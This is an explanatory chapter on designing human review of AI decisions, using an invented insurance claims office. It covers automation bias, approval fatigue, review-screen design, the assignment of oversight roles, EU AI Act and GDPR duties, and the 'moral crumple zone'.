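The list will omit any failure that whoever writes it doesn't think of, though sometimes someone else in the organisation has. Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators encountered them regularly, but the software's design made no allowance for them. The people who build, operate and supervise a system should therefore go through the rows together. They should do so again after any change in staffing or software, because removing one person can remove the means of recovering from an error even if every step stays the same.

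## Designing the review step so that people catch errors

Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another. In the claims office's failure analysis, the failure with the worst ratings was a handler approving the last 15 claims of the day unread. More time would help that handler, but it would do less for a colleague who reads every claim carefully and still accepts a wrong proposal.

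### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias affects people even when they can see the evidence themselves. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

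People can also miss a problem because the AI did not flag it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Both studies were small, and their systems made far more errors than a system in clinical use would, so the studies show that the effect exists but not how large it is in a clinic. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of actual patient care in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of a heart rhythm disorder in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to patients receiving unnecessary drugs.

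The problem may also arise with human advice. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Declining attention is a different problem from trusting the system too much, because it occurs even when no machine has suggested an answer. Reading claims is less monotonous than the monitoring Bainbridge described, but a handler may still read the thirtieth claim less closely than the third. Shorter spells of review, mixed with other work, address declining attention, but they would not help a handler who trusts the system too much even when alert.

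People also miss things more often when those things are rare. This is partly a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose an unusual phrase appears ten times as often in wrong proposals as in right ones. If half of all proposals were wrong, a handler who saw the phrase could be 91% sure of an error. At the claims office, where 4% are wrong, the chance is only 29%, so a handler who ignores the phrase will usually be right. Among the 200 claims about which the system is least confident, 16% of proposals are wrong, and the phrase would indicate an error 66% of the time. Sending reviewers the doubtful claims therefore gives them better reason to act on a suspicion.

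Time pressure is the simplest cause. As with the 15 unread claims, reminders and training don't give handlers more time, so each handler needs fewer claims.

| Cause | Sign at the claims office | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Handlers accept wrong proposals although the evidence is on the screen | Have them judge part of the claim before they see the proposal |
| Declining attention | Handlers catch fewer errors late in a long spell of review | Shorter spells, mixed with other work |
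| Rare errors | Handlers catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves | Concentrate review on doubtful claims |
| Time pressure | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows | Fewer claims for each handler, and no penalty for carrying claims over |

### What happens when people and AI decide together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports differences in Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

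People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as happens at the claims office.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust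 themselves.

The average result is mildly encouraging for the claims office, whose handlers make slightly fewer mistakes than the system (3% against 4%). It would be discouraging if a new version of the system cut its error rate to 2%.

Most of these experiments predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Even so, two largely separate sets of experiments agree, so the problem is probably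 not limited to older systems.

In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, either with their usual reference sources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial report suggests that the physicians may have gained so little because they prompted the model poorly, held on to a first diagnosis, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial tested none of these explanations.

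### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A reviewer may also stop checking because checking no longer seems worth the effort. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, expressed this as a mathematical model. A recruiter gains 1 for a correct decision about a candidate. After seeing the AI's signal, the recruiter believes with probability *P* that the candidate is good. The recruiter can decide on that basis, or pay a cost *C* to examine the candidate and find out for certain. Examination is worthwhile only if

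*C* ≤ *P* ≤ 1 − *C*

If *C* is 0.1, the recruiter examines a candidate only when the AI has at least a 10% chance of being wrong. The recruiter therefore examines fewer candidates as the AI becomes more accurate. This can reduce joint accuracy, until the AI makes so few errors that leaving them unchecked hardly matters. The model assumes that examination always reveals the truth, which makes effort look more valuable than it usually is.

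Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of people's skills, so the right answers were known. The recruiters worked either without AI or with a system that was 75%, 85% or almost 100% accurate, and those with a system were told what accuracy to expect. Software engineers had built the 75% and 85% systems for an earlier experiment, before chatbots became widespread. The table gives estimates for the last 32 applications, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

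| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Almost perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect systems were less accurate, but the evidence is weak. The gap between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance (*p* of about 0.5). On a second measure, which accounted for recruiters' confidence, the group with the worse system did better, but the result was only borderline statistically significant. The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 50% longer on each application than those with no AI, while those with the 85% system spent no extra time.

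In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) critiques the experiment and draws a different lesson, that the recruiters' main fault was intervening too much. The system was 85% accurate, but the recruiters' decisions were only 74% accurate, so for every 100 applications they must have introduced about 11 more errors than they corrected. They even rejected 15% of the recommendations from a system they knew was almost perfect. On this reading, making them more alert might have led them to intervene even more.

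Collins also doubts that a repeat of the experiment would show the same difference in accuracy. The instructions for the two imperfect systems differed in several words as well as in the percentage. They said, for instance, that one system had made "a few" mistakes and the other "some", so nobody can tell which difference the recruiters responded to.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

Oversight can also fail because reviewers change the wrong things. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, a team led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, report an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In summer 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose between the two in each pair. Some had no AI,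 while others had advice from a "generic" model that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, or from a "fair" model that ignored both. The models were random forests, an older machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

The professionals followed the two models equally often. Neither had much influence, since people chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the grades were far apart. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, and report seeing no automation bias.

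Yet the biased advice changed decisions. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against both women and Italians, even though the instructions had warned that relying on this model might lead to discrimination.

In interviews afterwards, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A reviewer with that attitude is unlikely to correct a bias that appears to suit the employer.

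Errors of this kind can be hard even to count. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving automation bias requires knowing what the person would have decided without the AI's influence. In hiring, a model's statistical measure of fairness may differ from what discrimination law requires, which depends heavily on context. The claims office can count errors more easily when checking amounts against a price list than when reviewing a refusal for "lack of reasonable care".

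### Changing what reviewers see, and when

**Judging a case before seeing the AI's output** is the most direct remedy for automation bias, because reviewers can't copy an answer they haven't seen. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists in the AI group of the Swedish MASAI trial read each mammogram without the system's marks before reading it with them. This order may have contributed to the trial's good results, but the trial can't establish that because it also changed how many people read each image.

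Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer can fail in two ways. Conti and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who notices a suspicious outline but drops the concern after seeing a low score from the AI. People may also defend their first answer against a correct suggestion, as the researchers in the GPT-4 trial suspected. Time is another problem, because a handler who judged the whole claim first would need the same 12 minutes as before. The office should therefore choose one question that matters. Judging the cause of damage independently might take a minute per claim, or about 17 hours a day across 1,000 claims.

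**Showing evidence beside the claim** makes checking easier. Sánchez notes that AI has helped most where its output points to something a clinician can inspect immediately. In a trial with 685 patients, a system that marked possible growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A written diagnosis is harder to check because doing so takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial in the review compared the two kinds of output directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites supporting research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to verify.

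At the office, linking each statement to the sentence or photograph behind it would add only a few seconds. But the links can't show what the system left out. The eye-tracking study suggests that marks may also draw attention away from unmarked material, so handlers need to see the original form as well as the extracts.

There is less evidence that **explanations** help than their popularity suggests. A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the Commission's experiment, the biased model influenced professionals even though they saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds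 of practice.

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation. But they compared these people with others working without AI, so the gain may not mean that people became better at spotting the AI's mistakes. An explanation can also improve results by persuading people to follow a system that is better than they are. Explanations can be inaccurate too. Sánchez notes that common methods construct them after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output.

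**Uncertainty displays** had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis either. A handler who sees "83% confident" still has to work out what to do about it. The office can make better use of the figure to decide which claims get a full review. Leaving it on the screen may encourage handlers to approve the system's output when it is wrong but its confidence score is high.

### Changing what reviewers must do

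**Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons** appeals to managers because it leaves a record. Sánchez cites an article in which Sokol argues that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation without appealing to the fact that the system made it. That is a professional opinion, and Sánchez identifies no trial showing that written reasons improve accuracy.

If handlers must explain only their overrides, accepting the AI's output becomes quicker than overriding it, which adds to automation bias. If they must explain every decision, at 20 seconds each, the explanations take more than five and a half hours a day, and handlers may paste in the same sentence each time. Marking the document that settled the question is quicker than writing a paragraph and easier for a colleague to check.

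**Training** in AI has not fully protected people from being misled by its errors. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model available. For half of them, the model's advice contained serious, deliberate errors in three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work in which language models seemed to help physicians more if the physicians had also been trained in AI, but that is a different benefit from resisting wrong advice.

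A 20-hour course for 25 handlers would take 500 hours, as much time as the whole office spent on decisions in two and a half days before AI. Training on specific errors the system makes, with examples from real claims, would be shorter. It should also include correct proposals that look wrong, because training only on errors could lead handlers to override proposals that are right.

**A second reviewer** helps only if the two reviewers work independently and someone settles their disagreements well. A reviewer who can see the first verdict may follow it, given how readily physicians followed wrong advice from a supposed human expert.

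The office's figures show why it matters how disagreements are settled. The table uses the earlier rates for a three-minute review (60% of wrong proposals caught, 1% of right ones spoiled) and assumes that two handlers err independently. In the last row, a senior handler spends 12 minutes on each disagreement, catching 80% of the wrong proposals and spoiling 1% of the right ones.

| Rule | Mistakes left per day | Hours per day |
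|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 25.6 | 50 |
| Two reviewers, and either can change the proposal | 25.5 | 100 |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to change it | 25.7 | 100 |
| Two reviewers, and a senior handler settles disagreements | 10.5 | 108 |

Under either of the two simple rules, a second reviewer doubles the hours spent on review and brings almost no benefit. If either handler can change a proposal, they catch more errors but also spoil twice as many correct proposals. If both must agree on a change, they spoil almost none but miss most of the errors. The gain comes from adding the senior handler, which takes fewer than eight extra hours. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a claim that misleads one handler is likely to mislead another.

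### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after a long run of almost entirely harmless ones. It combines several of the causes above. The requests are repetitive, bad ones are rare, each takes time to review, and the system has usually been right. IMDA's warning about constant requests therefore fits the research on attention and effort.

Splitting a workflow into more approvals can make this worse. Suppose an agent at the claims office asks for permission four times per claim instead of once, and each of the 40 faulty claims contains one wrong step. A handler now faces 4,000 requests a day instead of 1,000, and the share that are wrong falls from 4% to 1%. The chance that a request with the odd phrase is wrong falls from 29% to 9%. Checking every request for ten seconds would take 11 hours a day, and such a short look is unlikely to reveal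 much.

Telling handlers more firmly to read every request doesn't change these odds. The office would do better to remove requests that nobody ever has a reason to refuse, and to group related steps so that the handler sees their combined effect. A request to change bank details should also look different from a request to open a file, because if they look the same, handlers may approve both out of habit.

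### Repairing the review or checking the outcomes

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these poor results. Vaccaro and colleagues blame the processes that most experiments used, not the idea of combining people and AI. In those processes, the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person has the last word. Only three experiments in their 2024 analysis gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. The average result of those three was positive, but it could have been chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers call this finding exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

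Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks. A 2023 policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW is less sweeping. It recommends that organisations test human oversight and not rely on it where tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. Oversight has also worked in some cases. The Parliament Magazine article mentions British child welfare specialists who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and drivers who took over from automated cars in danger.

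Differences in what reviewers know explain much of the disagreement. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had a few facts about each applicant and no way to learn more. A person in that position who is less accurate than the system has little to contribute. A claims handler can phone the customer, and so may know something the system doesn't. Collins's argument is therefore strong for comparing an estimate with a price list, but much weaker for deciding whether a pipe burst.

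The other consideration is whether outcomes reveal mistakes, and how soon. Individual reviewers cannot easily notice some failures. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the overall pattern. The study exposed it by checking outcomes, which more careful approval of each alert would not have done.

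Outcome checks come too late for the first people harmed, and they depend on measuring the right thing. Sánchez describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. It predicted costs accurately but selected too few Black patients, because less was spent on them than on other patients who were equally ill. Similarly, a claims office that measured success by lower payouts would count a wrongly refused claim as a success.

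The evidence therefore doesn't support requiring people to approve every action as a general safeguard, or removing approval altogether. Approval makes sense where a wrong decision would do serious harm before its outcome could be seen and the reviewer has information or skill that the system lacks. Where neither is true, the handlers' time is better spent checking results. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend checking results, including those of overrides, even where people approve each decision, because reviewers can introduce their own biases. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that summarised their experiment, also concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

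### A review screen for one claim

Almost everything about the design of the claims office's original screen favours acceptance. The system's summary and proposed decision are at the top, with a large "accept" button, and the documents are behind a link. An "override" button opens a box where the handler must write an explanation.

The redesigned screen applies the remedies above to a water-damage claim. The screen, like the office, is invented, and the times are averages that add up to three minutes.

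| Stage | What the handler sees | What the handler does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge the cause | The customer's own account and the photographs, without the proposal | Chooses "burst pipe", "slow leak", "other" or "can't tell" | 60 |
| 2. Check the proposal | The proposed decision, with a link from each fact to its source and a label on any search that failed | Opens the sources for the facts that decide the claim | 70 |
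| 3. Compare | The handler's cause beside the system's | Continues if they match; otherwise finds the document that settles it, phones the customer or refers the claim | 10 |
| 4. Decide | "Accept", "change" and "refer", in the same size and needing the same number of clicks | Chooses one and marks the document that decided it | 40 |

Suppose a customer reports that a pipe burst yesterday. The photographs show wet plaster without brown rings, and the handler chooses "burst pipe". The system then proposes refusing the claim on the ground that the leak lasted for months. The handler can't accept this yet because the system's cause differs from the one they chose. The link beside "for months" leads to the customer's claim from two years ago, which was about a different ceiling. The handler changes the decision to payment and marks the customer's account of the burst pipe as the reason. On the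 original screen, the same handler would have read a fluent summary of a plausible slow leak, with no sign that its main fact came from another claim.

Disagreements take longer than three minutes. If 50 claims a day needed another nine minutes each, the daily review would take 57.5 hours instead of 50. The screen leaves out the system's confidence score and any general explanation of how the model works.

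A handler in a hurry could defeat stage 1 by choosing "burst pipe" every time, because it is the most common cause and would usually match the proposal. The office could check for this by comparing each handler's choices with those of colleagues who receive similar claims. It should look at a handler's workload before blaming them, since someone with 15 claims left at the end of the day has a strong reason to take shortcuts on any screen.

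## Assigning oversight roles, authority and responsibility

A better review screen helps a handler correct one claim, but it doesn't repair the fault that caused the wrong proposal. Staff also have to notice when the same fault keeps appearing, get it repaired, and be able to stop the system in the meantime. Unless the claims office assigns these jobs to particular people, everyone may assume that a colleague is doing them.

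### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and set out four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. An overseer can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it, they know about the danger and the action, they are able to carry the action out, and they want to.

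| Condition | What it means | How the role could fail at the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change the system or its effects | A handler marks a refusal as wrong after the letter has gone out, and nobody reopens the claim |
| Epistemic access (knowledge of the situation) | The overseer knows enough about the system, the risks and the possible actions | A handler can change any decision but sees only the system's summary |
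| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and follow it through | A handler is too exhausted to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risks, while giving other interests their due weight | A handler's bonus depends on the number of claims decided, so they accept doubtful proposals |

An overseer may have power only on paper, which Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". This happens when a stop button doesn't work, or when a workplace ignores the overseer's actions by default. A manager at the claims office could create a pseudo-option by routinely reversing the handlers' changes. How much power an overseer needs depends on the work. A factory robot that assists a person may need a stop button, whereas someone overseeing an AI tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations and report problems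 to its maker.

Gaube and colleagues add that an intervention must be feasible as well as permitted. A manager may have the authority to switch off the claims system but hesitate because 1,000 customers a day are waiting for decisions. The fallback plan from the failure analysis therefore gives the manager some of their power to intervene, because it makes switching off the system feasible.

The self-control condition covers circumstances that willpower can't overcome, as well as willpower itself. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing driverless vehicles that is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The overseer fails the condition, but the remedy is to redesign the job.

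Overseers of good character can also form the wrong intentions. In another of their examples, a human resources manager must invite the best candidates to interview and also oversee the AI system for unfairness. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable, the manager can't do both duties well. Holding overseers accountable may make them more attentive, but it can have a similar effect. An overseer who must file a report after every override may leave a wrong output alone for fear of being unable to justify the change.

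Sterz and colleagues derived the conditions by argument and did not test them. They also list 16 factors that may help or hinder an overseer, such as training, time pressure and expertise in the task, and accept that linking these to the conditions needs considerable empirical research. The conditions are still useful for finding out why a role doesn't work. They can help show, for example, whether a handler needs more training, more power or access to the original form.

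However, the conditions apply to each person separately. Suppose the system undervalues claims from one district by 5%. Each handler could meet all four conditions for their own claims and still miss this, because no single claim looks wrong. Someone else has to review the claims as a group.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of results over time, and compliance oversight of rules and contracts. In each layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, but the interventions differ. In the hospital example, a radiologist changes one patient's report. A clinical lead can suspend the AI tool for the conditions it handles badly and notify its supplier, and a compliance officer can use patient reports to require retraining.

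Information has to pass between the layers in a form the next person can use. In the air traffic control example, controllers see the system's faults first and developers can retrain it, but developers can't tell from a controller's complaint which calculation went wrong. System and safety engineers therefore diagnose the cause and turn the complaint into a technical specification. An office that appoints only reviewers and a software supplier has nobody to do this job.

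The paper's documentation template has three parts:

- **The task layer** records the task and its risks, the AI system and its known limits, the people who use it and how much discretion they have, and the organisation's rules.
- **The oversight layer** records the purpose of the oversight, the tools that support it, the overseers' skills, authority and responsibilities, and how they report problems. The organisation completes this part separately for each of the three layers it covers.
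- **The oversight process** records which signals the overseers watch and how often, how they assess risk, whether they decide by rule or by judgement, and what they can do about a problem.

Users first decide which layers they are responsible for, and may leave out the others. This keeps the work manageable, but it also lets an organisation leave out a layer because nobody is handling it. It would be safer to keep that layer's row and write "nobody" in it.

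### Two overseers who could each leave it to the other

In the hiring case, applicants record answers to interview questions, and an AI system transcribes them and scores each applicant's suitability from 0% to 100%. The completed template shows that poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores.

| Overseer | What they monitor | What they can do |
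|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Transcription errors and sound quality for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Technical benchmarks and fairness measures across all applicants | Warn the others, or stop the scoring |
| Compliance officers | Whether the problems that others report are fairness issues | Warn the others, stop the scoring, or suggest solutions |

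Gaube and colleagues do not identify the two overseers who might each have left the responsibility to the other, but the completed template suggests they could be the technician and the compliance officers. Each can stop the scoring, and all the overseers decide partly at their own discretion. If scores fell for applicants with a particular accent, the technician might report it and wait for a ruling on fairness, while the compliance officers waited for a fuller technical analysis. Meanwhile, the system would keep scoring applicants.

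The air traffic control template also lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors as a risk. Both have the authority to override the AI system, and both should keep it so that whoever sees a danger first can act. An organisation can let several people stop a system but give one of them the duty to do so in circumstances it has defined in advance.

### A role table for the claims office

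The table applies these ideas to the invented claims office, in the design where a handler decides every claim.

| Role | Duties | Powers | Information | Escalation path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer (a claims handler) | Decide each claim; report faults that could affect other claims | Accept, change or refer a proposal; carry unread claims over to the next day | The customer's account, the photographs, and the proposal with its sources | A senior handler for a hard claim; the audit lead, on the same day, for a suspected fault |
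| Audit lead | Check a sample of decisions; look for patterns; check that the office meets its legal duties | Reopen claims; suspend the system for any type of claim | All decisions, changes, complaints and system logs | The system owner for repairs; the executive if the owner disagrees or hasn't replied within a working day |
| System owner (the manager who runs the workflow) | Keep the system and the review working; get faults repaired; provide enough time for review | Change settings; pause the whole system; move handlers to review; require the supplier to act | Audit results, workloads, and the supplier's notices of changes | The executive, if a repair needs more money or the office makes more than 30 mistakes a day |
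| Executive | Decide whether and for what the office uses the system; answer for the workflow | Withdraw the system; approve its return after a suspension; pay for more staff | A monthly report from the audit lead, and immediate notice of any suspension | The board, and the regulator where the law requires it |

The limit of 30 mistakes a day is the number the handlers made without AI. Above it, the office is doing worse than before.

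The audit lead reports to the executive, not to the system owner. Managers will probably judge the owner partly by how much time the system saves, and each suspension reduces that saving. An owner who also did the audits would have the same conflict as the human resources manager in Sterz and colleagues' example. In a smaller office one person might have to hold two of the roles, but the system owner and the audit lead should still be different people. Each role also needs a deputy with the same powers, or nobody can suspend the system when the audit lead is on holiday.

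Suppose a handler finds that the system has confused a customer's new leak with an old claim about a different ceiling. The handler corrects the claim and reports the fault, and a colleague reports a similar one that afternoon. The audit lead searches the week's decisions and finds several more, all from customers with an earlier water-damage claim. She suspends the system for those customers, who make about 60 claims a day, and reopens the refused claims.

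Handlers must now decide those 60 claims unaided, which takes 12 hours a day instead of three. The system owner, who has to find the extra nine hours, would rather keep the system running and warn the handlers about the fault. He can make that case to the executive but can't restart the system himself. His job is to get the supplier to repair the fault and to show that the repair works. Without the table, the two handlers would probably have corrected their own claims and moved on to the next.

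### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the companies that make high-risk systems and the organisations that use them separate duties. Article 14 requires the maker, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A guide by the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces the article as the EU adopted it in 2024. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

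- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

At least two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before the deployer acts on it. Some exceptions apply in policing, migration and asylum.

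The most important duty for an office is in Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so it doesn't prescribe job titles. However, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. An organisation can't do that reliably unless someone has the power and the duty to suspend the system.

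Sterz and colleagues compared these provisions with their four conditions, using the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024. The rights to override and stop a system correspond to power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding it correspond to knowledge. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent because the law is concerned with conduct. A deployer might therefore appoint a trained overseer with a stop button but pay them by the number of outputs they approve. It isn't clear whether a court would accept that as effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14(4) mentions understanding the output but not the input. At the claims office, a proposal might be easy to understand but rest on a photograph of the wrong room.

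Deployers that breach Article 26 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two. The duties fall on the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, so an employee doesn't take them over by becoming its overseer.

The 2026 amendment postponed these duties. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. It describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged. Systems in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), although the position of public authorities is less clear.

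The delay was partly meant to allow time for technical standards. AESIA's guide, last revised in December 2025, lists prEN 18229-1, the draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, as still under development. The first standard to gain official recognition under the Act covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported its publication in December 2026 and explained that providers who follow it are presumed to meet the Act's quality management rules. Following the draft oversight standard doesn't yet give providers the same protection. Even a finished standard may not settle the matter because, as Sterz and colleagues note, courts will still have to decide whether the oversight in a particular case was effective.

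Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The guidelines treat oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The invented claims office would probably fall outside the category because it handles property damage, while the insurance uses in Annex III concern life and health insurance.

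### Data protection and platform work

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply even if a system isn't high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

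A decision is still automated if a person merely passes on the system's answer. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that a company that calculates a credit score can itself be making an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

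This affects the claims office's alternative design, in which the system settles 800 claims a day without a handler. Paying a claim in full is unlikely to cause difficulty, but refusing to repair someone's home probably affects them significantly enough to come under Article 22. Sending every refusal to a handler helps only if the handler examines the claim and is free to pay it. Arthur Cox reports that EU governments have agreed a negotiating position on simplifying data protection law, so the rules may change.

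The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly protects overseers from their own employer, which neither the GDPR nor Article 26(2) of the AI Act does. The directive covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms, and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The people who oversee a platform's automated decisions must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this job. A person must also take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

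Other employers could copy this protection in their policies. It addresses a weakness in Sterz and colleagues' fourth condition, because an overseer who expects to suffer for stopping a profitable system has a reason not to stop it. At the claims office, the audit lead needs the protection most, since her suspensions create work for a fellow manager.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person closest to an automated system can be blamed for its failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

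One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators then cut the supply of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated called the operators' actions the main factor in turning a small fault into a serious accident, but also criticised their training, procedures and control room design.

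Prosecutors divided blame similarly after the death in Tempe, charging the test vehicle's operator but not Uber. She had been watching her phone, so the case also shows that a person in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault. But it is unfair to treat her conduct as the whole explanation. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens.

The claims office could easily do the same to a handler. In the three-minute review, handlers catch 60% of the 40 wrong proposals each day and miss the other 16. If the 25 handlers share the work equally, each will miss about three a week, even when working exactly as the office planned. When one of those mistakes leaves a family in a flooded house, a manager may look up who pressed "accept" and discipline that person. But the manager accepted 16 missed errors a day when choosing the design, and disciplining one handler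 won't reduce that number.

Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the power to affect it, enough knowledge, and self-control. An investigator could judge blame more fairly by asking whether the handler had time to open the documents, whether the screen showed the customer's own account, and whether the office would have accepted a different decision. If the answers are yes, the handler may deserve criticism. If not, the investigator should ask who set the time limit and designed the screen. The researchers warn against treating this moral test as a legal one.

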